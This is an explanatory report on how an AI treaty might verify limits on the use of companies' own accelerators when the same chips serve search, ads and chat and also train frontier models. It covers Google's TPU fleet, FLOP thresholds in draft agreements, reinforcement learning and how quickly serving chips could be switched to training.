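# Verifying how a company uses its own AI chips when they serve search and ads and also train frontier models

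## What runs on a company's own AI chips, and why does the mix make checking hard?

Google, Meta, Baidu and a few other companies design some of the chips that run their AI systems. They install these chips in their own data centres and use them to rank search results, choose advertisements, answer chat assistant users and train new AI models, all at the same time. These chips are accelerators, processors that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than general-purpose chips. Google's accelerator is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), now in its eighth generation. Most other AI developers buy graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia.

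A treaty on advanced AI could restrict such chips in two ways. A capacity limit would cap the number of accelerators, or the total computing power, that a party could own. A use-based limit would let a party own any number of chips but prohibit some kinds of work, above all frontier training, the computation that creates or substantially improves a model at or beyond the current best. The use-based limit would appeal to a company that depends on search and advertising, since those services could continue and grow. It is also harder to check, because a chip carries no trace of the work it did last week, whereas an inspector can, at least in principle, count chips.

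The company that owns and runs the chips (the operator) would have to show that it complies, and a foreign government or international body (the verifier) would examine its claims. Google and similar companies run mixed fleets, in which one operator's accelerators serve products, train the models behind those products, and train frontier models. If operators instead kept frontier training in separate buildings with separate hardware, the verifier could concentrate on those buildings.

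### Accelerators, pods and schedulers

An accelerator consists mainly of circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, with fast memory beside them. One chip is too small for the largest models, so operators connect many chips with a dedicated network that is much faster than ordinary data-centre links. Google calls such a group a pod, and the part of a pod that works on one job a slice. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the generation that Google first deployed in 2020. Each rack held 64 chips, and 64 racks made a machine of 4,096. Optical switches between the racks let Google combine any of them into one slice without moving a cable. A 256-chip job on the previous generation needed 256 adjacent idle chips, while on the TPU v4 it could use any four idle racks in the machine. An inspector who knows where a chip is therefore does not know which other chips it is working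 with.

The scheduler is the program that decides which job gets which chips. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a 2026 conference paper by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues on Google's TPU fleet, describes this as a packing problem. Each job may need a particular type of chip, arrangement of chips and location. Jobs start and finish all the time, and the scheduler has to fit them together without leaving gaps too small or too scattered to use. When it needs room, it tends to interrupt medium-sized jobs, because restarting very large ones wastes a lot of chip time and very small ones soon finish anyway. Google may also leave some machines partly idle on purpose, so that urgent work can start more easily. Idle chips are therefore normal in a well-run fleet and are not, by themselves, evidence of anything.

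### Training and inference

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training sets these numbers, and inference uses them to produce outputs.

Training repeats a short cycle many times over. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model and measure how far its predictions miss the right answers. In the backward pass, they calculate for every weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly; the resulting set of numbers is the gradient. The chips then pool their gradients, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If N chips each handle a share of the examples, the update is

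w(new) = w(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where w stands for the weights, g₁ to g_N for the gradients from the individual chips, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. The sum in brackets forces the chips to synchronise. In the standard method no chip can start the next cycle until the contributions of all the others have arrived. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, put the consequence bluntly to reporters in April 2026, according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*: "if any one chip fails, computation stops." Operators guard against this by saving a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, at intervals.

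Besides splitting the examples among chips, operators split each large table of weights across several chips, or give each chip a few of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results along. Jouppi and colleagues note that practitioners often combine these methods. All of them require heavy traffic between chips.

Inference needs only the forward pass, in which the chips apply the model's unchanged weights to a new input. A language model runs one forward pass for each token in its answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. Large models are spread across several chips, so serving chips also exchange data, but one copy of a model uses far fewer chips than the training run that produced it.

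Wongpanich and colleagues divide inference at Google into real-time serving, which aims to respond quickly to a waiting user, and bulk inference, which aims to process as much as possible. The load from real-time serving rises and falls with user demand, while the load from training is steadier. Bulk inference fits neither pattern well, and it is sometimes part of training. For example, developers can run a large model to produce outputs that a smaller one learns from, or to generate artificial training data.

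### Three kinds of work, and one that straddles them

A use-based limit would also require telling frontier training apart from other training, because much of the training in a mixed fleet is for recommendation models. These models rank ads, videos or search results by predicting what a particular person will click or watch. Jouppi and colleagues report that advertising, search ranking, YouTube and the Google Play store use such models.

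A recommendation model works mostly with categories: the words in a query, the video on offer, the advertiser. It looks up each category in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The tables for one model can fill several terabytes, so operators have to spread them over the memory of many chips. Operators also retrain these models often on fresh records of what users did, because tastes, prices and the stock of advertisements keep changing. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's production advertising models learn from more than a trillion examples and answer well over 100,000 requests per second.

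This kind of training continues for as long as the business does, so a verifier who found backward passes and gradient exchange in one of Google's data centres would be seeing normal activity. Individual jobs, however, are much smaller than frontier training runs. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) studied the initial training of Google's advertising models on a system of 128 TPU v4 chips. Its five test models, which account for more than half of the production workloads in that area, each have between 50 and 300 million weights outside their embedding tables. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that GPT-3 needed 10,000 GPUs. Frontier runs have grown a great deal since. Job size is therefore a clue to the kind of training, provided that the verifier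 has a reliable record of which chips belonged to which job.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between serving and frontier training less clear. Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Reinforcement learning is a common post-training method. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, many times. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and a weight update makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, since the chips run forward passes with fixed weights as they would for a paying user, while only the update is training in the narrow sense.

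Google designs hardware for this combination. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists its new serving chip as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes millions of agents practising in simulated environments that a model generates. Much of the work of improving a frontier model can therefore look similar to serving it when each chip is viewed separately.

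### What is public about the mix

The most detailed breakdown that Google has published covers training only, and it is four years old. Jouppi and colleagues recorded what the company's TPU v4 chips trained over 30 days in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT:

| Type of model | Share of TPU v4 training, October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Large language models | 31% |
| BERT models (smaller language models, which analyse text) | 26% |
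| Recommendation and similar models | 24% |
| Convolutional networks (mostly for images) | 12% |
| Recurrent networks (an older design for sequences) | 2% |

Over 90% of training at Google ran on TPUs at the time. Large language models, the category that includes today's frontier systems, accounted for less than a third of the training on these chips, and presumably some of those were not frontier models. Slice sizes also varied widely. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 43% of slices had 64 chips or fewer, and 8% had 2,048 or more.

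The evidence on the balance between training and inference is older still. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured the energy the company's AI work used in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, AI accounted for 10% to 15% of Google's energy use, although it made up 70% to 80% of the arithmetic operations. The researchers could separate training from inference on both TPUs and GPUs, so at least the operator could make the distinction a treaty would need. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) summarises estimates from before chat assistants were widely used, which put inference at 35% to 60% of AI energy use. These estimates are out of date, and their range is too wide to be of much use as a benchmark.

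Recent figures come from outsiders and describe AI developers in general, so they cannot substitute for Google's own numbers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adopts an estimate that about 40% of computing power went to training in 2024, and assumes the same for 2025. In the forecast behind that estimate, the share stays at 40% in 2026 and falls to 20% by the end of 2027. Research experiments do not count as training in these figures, which matters for a company with a large laboratory. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, similarly projects that inference will make up 85% of AI computing load by 2028.

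The 2026 fleet paper contains little that a verifier could use. Wongpanich and colleagues show that jobs needing an "extra-large" number of chips took a growing share of Google's internal work over one year. They compare the efficiency of training, real-time serving and bulk inference but give no share for any of the three, and one of their comparisons labels the groups of workloads only as segments A, B and C. They say that they cannot provide specifics of their production measurements beyond the examples in the paper. Google has these figures, though. Wongpanich and colleagues consider it critical to know which workloads consume the most computing, because the answer drives nearly every design decision, including how many chips to assign to training and how many to inference.

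Outsiders therefore don't know how Google currently divides its chip-hours (one accelerator working for one hour) among serving, recommendation training and frontier training, or what share goes to reinforcement learning and what share stands idle. Even a figure from this year would soon be out of date. In their preprint, Wongpanich and colleagues (2025) write that an AI fleet's workload changes rapidly as new models appear and user demand grows, whereas demand on ordinary web data centres has mostly settled into known patterns and scientific programmes fix much of the demand on supercomputers in advance. A verifier who saw training rise from 30% to 45% of a fleet's work in a year would have trouble telling whether that was suspicious.

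Less is publicly known about the other operators. Meta designs accelerators called MTIA, which it first used to rank and recommend content and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it trained its Llama language models mainly on Nvidia GPUs. It has also recently turned to Google's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Its fleet therefore mixes hardware from at least three designers as well as types of work. Baidu runs one of China's main search engines, designs accelerators called Kunlun and trains the Ernie family of language models. No current breakdown of chip-hours by type of work appears to be public for either company.

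### The 2026 split of the TPU

If operators used one type of chip for training and another for serving, a verifier could learn something about use merely by counting each type. Google took a step in that direction on 22 April 2026, when it announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU: the 8t, for training, and the 8i, for inference. The trade press called this the first split in the history of the TPU, although Google was already running inference on a separate chip, the TPU v4 Lite, in 2020. Gupta and Mugazambi, both of Google Cloud, give the specifications:

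| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Chips in one pod | 9,600 | 1,152 connected, up to 1,024 active |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Peak speed per chip, 4-bit numbers | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS |
| Main memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |

A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. On this measure the serving chip reaches 80% of the training chip's speed, a modest gap for chips with different purposes. The comparison has no figures for the more precise number formats that training usually relies on, so the gap there could be larger. The pods differ far more than the chips, with about 121,000 petaFLOPS in a full 8t pod and a little over 10,000 in a full 8i pod, a ratio of roughly twelve to one.

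The networks also suit different traffic. A 3D torus is a grid whose opposite edges connect. It works well when each chip exchanges data mainly with its neighbours, as in much of training. Boardfly shortens the longest path between any two chips from 16 steps, in a torus of 1,024 chips, to seven, which helps when any chip may need data quickly from any other.

Google says each chip can do the other's work. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", but that specialisation brings large gains in efficiency. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both systems "support the full AI lifecycle". In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which uses the same silicon as the 8t, the training chip, for confidential inference on sensitive data. According to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, customers can also use it to adapt models to their own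 data and to train agents by reinforcement learning. Specialisation affects how much efficiency is lost when a chip is used for the wrong purpose, and how much time and effort switching takes. These vary with the model and the network.

The division between the two chips is also awkward for a treaty, because it doesn't separate frontier development from ordinary work. Google describes the 8t as suited to large-scale pre-training and to embedding-heavy workloads, and only the 8t has the SparseCore, a circuit that speeds up embedding lookups. Frontier pre-training and the retraining of advertising models therefore belong on the same type of chip. The 8i is meant for both serving, the most ordinary use of a fleet, and post-training, a stage of frontier development. A count of 8t and 8i chips would show something about the operator's plans, but not how much frontier training took place.

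The split has not yet reached Google's customers either. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon". The two generally available versions were Ironwood, the seventh generation, with 9,216 chips to a pod, and Trillium, the sixth. Google markets both for training and inference.

### One company at every layer

When an AI developer rents computing power, the cloud provider bills for a certain number of chips over a certain period and the developer pays, so at least two independent companies have a record of it. Their interests conflict over the amount, which gives each a reason to keep good accounts, and a verifier could compare the two. For example, SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, puts the commitment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at more than a million of Google's TPUs. Anthropic would buy about 400,000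 of these and rent about 600,000 through Google Cloud. The contracts and invoices for the rented chips would show how many Anthropic had and when, though they might not show whether the chips were training or serving models.

Google's own work produces no such pair of records, because Google writes any internal accounts that exist. It leads the design of the accelerator and builds the network that joins the chips into pods. It also develops XLA, the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, and runs the scheduler that assigns jobs. When search and the Gemini models take turns using the same pod, no money passes between independent firms and no outside engineer needs to be present.

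Google still uses outside suppliers for its TPUs. Tom's Hardware reported at the April launch that MediaTek had joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth-generation chips, and that TSMC makes them. These companies' records could help a verifier estimate how many TPUs exist, which is needed to check a capacity limit, but they contain nothing about what the chips did after delivery.

Google now also designs some of its own hosts, the general-purpose processors that feed data to each group of accelerators and start its programs. TPU v4 machines used AMD hosts. The 8t and 8i use Google's own processor, Axion, while the 8tx uses AMD hosts again. The choice of host matters because a part from another firm offers one of the few ways for someone other than the operator to possibly vouch for what a machine was running.

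The operator's control of the software also makes it harder to learn what normal activity looks like. Wongpanich and colleagues describe a system that continuously tunes about 70% of the TPU training fleet, and they track how single compiler changes alter the efficiency of the 150 most costly workloads. The same advertising model may therefore use a chip differently in autumn than in spring, for innocent reasons that only the operator can explain. A verifier who took measurements in spring would have to repeat them or take the operator's word.

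Some of Google's TPUs do work for outside customers. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier laboratories, trading firms and universities, and some customers now install the chips in their own data centres. Google operates the chips it rents out, but customers choose what runs on them, and Google may not operate the installed chips at all. A treaty that held Google responsible for its fleet would have to specify which of these chips the fleet includes.

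## What exactly would a limit on use forbid?

After deciding whose chips a treaty covers, negotiators would have to define the work those chips may not do. They could choose among four kinds of rule. The first would cap the FLOP used in any one training run, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The second would cap the share of a fleet's chip-hours spent on training. The third would restrict certain chips to serving users, and the fourth would allow the chips to run only approved models. Search and advertising could continue in some form under any of these rules, but each rule would be hard to apply to some of the ordinary work of a mixed fleet.

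### A ceiling on each training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft agreement. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the inspections. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets the Strict Threshold, the amount of computation "above which training runs are prohibited", at 10²⁴ FLOP.

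Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which also applies to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the operator must report it, submit the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The rules apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which would include a pod of 32 of Google's sixth-generation TPUs. Operators must count either the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower a total by changing the number format.

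Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for setting a numerical limit where a description would invite arguments over interpretation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, and they disagree widely about how much compute makes a training run illegal, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's figure is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues want a margin because better algorithms and data let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model each year.

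Existing law uses FLOP thresholds to trigger duties, not bans. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that neither attaches any obligation to inference. Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. A ceiling on training compute would not account for capability gained through inference.

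### Shares, named chips and approved models

A ceiling on the training share would limit the fraction

training share = chip-hours spent on training / all chip-hours in the fleet

None of the thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* limits the share of a company's chip capacity that can go to training. Such a limit would allow more training in a larger fleet, though it looks attractive for a company like Google, which already keeps accounts of what its chips do. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. That is about 280,000 chip-hours, which 1% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s would supply in twelve days. A share limit low enough to prevent such a run would also stop nearly all product training.

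A serving-only rule would reserve certain chips for inference. Article VII of MIRI's draft lets the technical body restrict the links between chips, or their arithmetic and memory speed, "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the things that engineers should start developing early. No current TPU is inference-only, since Google markets even its serving chip for reinforcement learning. The rule would also leave the remaining chips unrestricted, so in practice it would only limit the fleet's capacity outside the serving group.

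Under an approved-model list, the operator would register the weights of each model, and the verifier would check that the chips ran only registered weights. MIRI's draft comes close to this for inference. Its notes allow data centres to keep running old models, including versions of ChatGPT that exist when the agreement starts. For training, the technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those.

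Some proposals also limit computing speed. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP with a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The second limit applies to the speed of the whole inference cluster, so a popular assistant could reach it by gaining users, without becoming more capable.

### Advertising models

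Whether the constant retraining of advertising models breaks a FLOP ceiling depends on where one run ends and the next begins, and Article II has no rule for that. Suppose each day's update takes 10²¹ FLOP. Each update alone is below even the reporting threshold, but their total reaches that threshold on the tenth day and the post-training ceiling of 10²³ after 100 days. *Keep the Future Human* does have a rule, which adds together the original training, the fine-tuning, and the computation that prepared the data to get a fine-tuned model's total. This makes sense for a language model that developers improve in stages, but a constantly retrained advertising model would eventually exceed any ceiling, though it might be no more capable than it was a year earlier.

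A limit on use can no longer rely on size to separate advertising models from frontier models. The Google advertising models described earlier are much smaller than frontier models, but Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) now trains "at LLM scale on several thousand of the latest-generation GPUs", with billions of weights outside its tables and trillions inside them, according to Meta (2026). Meta (2025) called GEM the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry. A foundation model is a large, general model that serves as the basis for others. GEM reads users' activity histories with attention, the operation at the core of language models, and it trains on the same kind of hardware that Meta used to train Llama.

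Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of where GEM would stand. The company reports that 20% to 25% of the chips' peak speed goes into the model's arithmetic. The time needed to reach a ceiling is

time = ceiling / (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved)

If "several thousand" means 4,000 and each GPU is only as fast as an H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, GEM's training would pass MIRI's reporting threshold after about three hours and the Strict Threshold after 12 to 15 days. It would take four or five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. Newer chips would shorten these times.

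So an advertising model could be illegal under the strictest proposal and far below the limit under the loosest, though it might not stay far below. Meta says the computation used to train GEM quadrupled in twelve months. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in five years, enough to go from the lowest limit to the highest.

Article IV of MIRI's draft lets the technical body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Advertising could qualify, since a model that predicts clicks seems unlikely to lead to superintelligence. But an exemption would make verification harder, because counting operations would not be enough. Inspectors would have to establish that the run really trained an advertising model, and to do that they would need to see records of what people did on Facebook and Instagram.

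The other rules run into the same problem. A share ceiling that counts GEM penalises a business the treaty meant to spare, while one that excludes GEM requires someone to distinguish it from frontier training. A serving-only rule would move GEM's training to the unrestricted chips, where frontier training would also take place. Under an approved-model list, each retraining produces unregistered weights. Negotiators could register a type of model instead of exact weights, much as Article IV lets the technical body approve small changes to a training procedure in advance. They would then have to decide how much a model could change before it counted as a different one.

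### Borrowed text, overnight batches and small experiments

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The larger model's weights don't change, so on a narrow reading of Article II only the smaller model's run counts. *Keep the Future Human* counts the training of both, which closes that gap. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so under a ceiling of 10²⁴ any model that learned from its outputs, however small, would exceed the limit before its own training began. The verifier would also need to know which model wrote the training text, and a FLOP total doesn't show that.

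Overnight batch inference, such as summarising a large store of documents, is harmless under most rules, but it weakens a ceiling on training's share of chip-hours because it increases the total. An operator that uses 40 chip-hours for training and 60 for serving has a training share of 40%. If serving doubles to 120, training can double to 80 without changing the share. Negotiators would also have to settle whether idle chip-hours count towards the total.

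Small experiments raise the opposite difficulty, since many insignificant runs may add up to a significant amount of compute. MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, so a thousand experiments of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each could use nine times the Strict Threshold without being reported. Article II does include large-scale searches over hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, so a coordinated search might count as one run. Unrelated experiments would not, and the draft relies on separate restrictions on research to deal with those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. A share ceiling would cover experiments if its definition of training included research.

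The table applies each rule to each case, taking MIRI's 10²⁴ as the FLOP ceiling.

| Case | FLOP ceiling per run | Ceiling on training share | Serving-only chips | Approved-model list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising model, retrained daily | Permits it, unless the days add up | Uses up the allowance | Moves it to other chips | Blocks each update, unless the list covers model types |
| GEM, at language-model scale | Forbids it after about two weeks of training, unless exempt | Uses up much of the allowance | Moves it to other chips, beside any frontier training | Requires approval for each version |
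| Text generated for reinforcement learning | Depends on whether generation counts | Depends on whether generation counts | Permits it | Forbids it, since the model keeps changing |
| Distillation | Counts the small model; the large one only under an adding rule | Counts only the small model's training | Permits the writing, not the training | Permits a listed large model; the small one needs approval |
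| Overnight batch inference | Ignores it | Lets the operator train more | Permits it | Permits it for listed models |
| Thousands of small experiments | Permits them | Counts them, if research is training | Moves them to other chips | Forbids them without an exemption |

### Does reinforcement learning make the distinction useless?

Three of the four rules depend on a distinction between training and inference. That distinction is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and only the weight updates are training in the narrow sense. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay based on about a week of research, argues that producing and scoring the attempts takes a large fraction of the computation. If a treaty allowed inference unconditionally, an operator could use most of a serving fleet to improve a frontier model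 and need only a small number of chips for the updates. Limits on the links between chips would also constrain reinforcement learning less, because attempts contain far less data than gradients.

A definition could settle whether the attempts count as training. Article II names reinforcement learning as a kind of training, and the attempts are part of that process, so the natural reading is to count them. If attempts make up 90% of the computation, a project whose updates use 10²³ FLOP uses 10²⁴ in total. The project is exactly at MIRI's post-training ceiling if only the updates count, and at ten times the ceiling if the attempts count too. Researchers have not agreed on a convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a dispute over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and inference. Even if the attempts count, the verifier still has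 to find out which inference belonged to a training project, and a definition doesn't make that easier.

A better way to tell public use from training is to check which model produced the text. A public assistant runs the same weights for every user until the company releases a new version, whereas in reinforcement learning, according to the essay, the weights currently change every few minutes. The arithmetic is alike in both cases, but a verifier who could match outputs to registered weights could tell them apart. This is a considerable advantage of the approved-model list. However, the list can miss distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of a large model that may itself be registered and unchanging.

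The essay also proposes stricter accounting, and its author thinks any one of three measures would probably make training with current algorithms impractical: tracing more than 95% of a fleet's computation to declared serving, clearing the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputing a sample of outputs so precisely that almost nothing undeclared could pass. The 95% figure assumes that a state might hide about 5% of its chips elsewhere, in which case closer accounting of the declared fleet would add little. The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these standards, though a later note in the essay calls them feasible on short notice. The author estimates that the measures would gain about a year, and expects that AI systems capable of inventing new training methods could shorten it.

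The argument from reinforcement learning therefore counts most against rules that permit inference as a category, such as the share ceiling and the serving-only rule, and less against rules that specify the model. Scher and Thiergart partly anticipated this in 2024, when they based their analysis on the size of pre-training runs but warned that later agreements might have to focus on inference or post-training.

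### Are totals enough?

More generally, researchers disagree about how much detail a verifier needs. Some who design verification systems expect totals to fail against a determined violator. They think a model's training FLOP or a fleet's training share is too little information to tell whether the operator obeyed the rules that governments care about, so the verifier has to collect evidence on individual workloads. Baker and colleagues write that even if a verifier could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, someone would still have to show that this reduced the danger. Many of the rules they consider concern a model's properties. For example, a developer might have to test whether a model helps with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely, and no total could verify that the developer had done so.

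Others accept coarse rules because inspectors could check them soon. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can probably identify the type of a large workload and the amount of computation it used, mostly from information they already hold. Finding out more, such as what data a developer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. The paper includes companies that provide computing power mainly to themselves, such as Meta, but it lists how to make checks hard to evade as an unsolved problem. Its evidence is also weaker for a mixed fleet, because the company under suspicion is the one that holds the information.

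Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use totals without trusting them completely. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the two then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The lower the ceiling on training compute, the more exact the register must be. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires 280,000 chip-hours, about 0.4% of one month's capacity, and could be hidden even in a very good register. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 280 million chip-hours, nearly a third of a year's capacity, so a fairly rough register could be enough to rule it out. GEM would also fall under that higher ceiling, so the verifier would not need to look into Meta's advertising business. But the ceiling would permit new models trained with more than a hundred times the compute of DeepSeek-R1,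 which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would itself have been prohibited under MIRI's draft.

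## How fast can serving chips be turned into training chips?

Even a perfect register of chip use covers only the past, and the operator could give the same chips different work the next day. How much that matters depends on reassignment time and breakout time. Reassignment time is how long the operator needs to switch a set of chips from serving to training. Breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, is the time from diverting the first chip to finishing a forbidden training run. If breakout takes a year, inspectors can notice the change and governments can act on it, but if it takes only a week, they will probably be too late.

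### The steps

To train on serving chips, an operator has to move users' requests elsewhere, stop the serving programs, connect the freed chips into a suitable group, load the training program and weights, and start the run. Most of the public detail comes from Google's papers on the TPU v4, which describe work meant to keep expensive machines busy, not to help verify a treaty.

Moving requests is quick if other chips have room for them. The operator sends new requests to other copies of the model and lets the chips finish the answers they have begun. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the cloud provider Atlas Cloud's reprint of DeepSeek's own account, reports that DeepSeek's models wrote 20 to 22 tokens per second on average in February 2025. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes about a minute and a half, and a 10,000-token answer takes about eight minutes.

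Serving programs are easier to stop than training programs, because stopping a training program loses any work done since its last checkpoint. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's scheduler, Borg, stops lower-priority jobs to make room for more important ones. Borg can also make room for a very large job by packing several small jobs into fewer racks, or by moving a job that spans several racks to another pod. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google's jobs, whatever their size, had all their chips available together more than 95% of the time. That suggests Google rarely has much trouble gathering the chips a job needs, but Wongpanich and colleagues don't report how many minutes it takes to stop or start a job.

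Google has described regrouping more fully than the other steps. Borg proposes a set of vacant racks, and a program called Pod Manager tells the optical switches which racks to join. Tiny mirrors inside the switches steer light from one cable to another and turn in milliseconds. Google has said the whole reconfiguration takes about ten seconds. A job that fills a TPU v4 pod of 4,096 chips needs about 3,000 connections across 48 switches, and Pod Manager makes only those not already in place. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same 64-chip building blocks and optical switches in every training generation from the TPU v4 to the 8t.

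Rewiring is also routine because Pod Manager sets up connections for each arriving job. Zu and colleagues count many tens of thousands of connection changes per pod per day, so an outsider who saw a burst of rewiring could not infer much from it.

Before the job starts, each machine runs a small sample workload and compares its hardware readings with fixed limits. If a machine fails this check, Borg chooses other racks. Each chip then finds its neighbours and receives a routing table that Google's engineers worked out in advance. The operator also has to compile the training program, but Wongpanich and colleagues note that it can do this beforehand on cheaper general-purpose processors and store the result.

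A run that starts from scratch begins with random weights and so has almost nothing to load. A run that resumes or improves an existing model has to read its saved state, and the time is simply

loading time = size of the saved state / reading speed

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from a company that designs ways to verify AI hardware, considers a model with 60 trillion weights. Training it takes at least 8 bytes per weight, because the chips store other numbers besides the weights, so the saved state is 480 terabytes. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports Google's claim that its 8t systems can read 10 terabytes per second from storage, ten times the speed of the previous generation. Loading the saved state would take 48 seconds at the new speed and eight minutes at the old one. DeepSeek's *open infra index*,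 a list of software that the company has released, gives a speed of 6.6 tebibytes per second for a storage system of 180 machines, which would load the same state in a little over a minute.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Move users' requests away | 1.5 to 8 minutes for answers to finish | DeepSeek's output speed, from Atlas Cloud |
| Stop the serving programs | No published time | Serving has no progress to save |
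| Regroup the chips | Milliseconds for the mirrors, about 10 seconds in all | Google, for the TPU v4 |
| Check hardware, set up the network | No published time | Steps from Zu and colleagues |
| Load the weights | 1 to 8 minutes for 480 terabytes | Speeds from StorageReview and DeepSeek |
| Start the run | No published time; "huge startup overhead" for the largest jobs | Wongpanich and colleagues |

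The published figures add up to less than twenty minutes, but they leave out the hardware checks and the start-up of a very large job, which is probably the slowest technical step. A first attempt on tens of thousands of chips that had never trained together would take longer, perhaps days, because engineers would have to find and replace faulty parts. Moving users to other chips could take longer still. Redirecting requests is easy, but at a busy hour no other chips may have room for them, and the operator would then have to wait for demand to fall or turn users away.

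### Lending chips at night

DeepSeek makes this change every day. It serves its models on all of its machines during the daytime peak, then moves some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud gives the figures for 24 hours in late February 2025. At the peak, the service occupied 278 machines, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The average was 226.75 machines. The share of peak capacity that serving did not need, averaged over the day, was

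1 − average / peak = 1 − 226.75 / 278 ≈ 18%

or about 51 machines and 410 GPUs. DeepSeek doesn't say how long a switch takes, but lending for one night makes sense only if the change uses up a small part of it. The company has to free machines in blocks, since one copy of the system that writes answers spans 18 of them.

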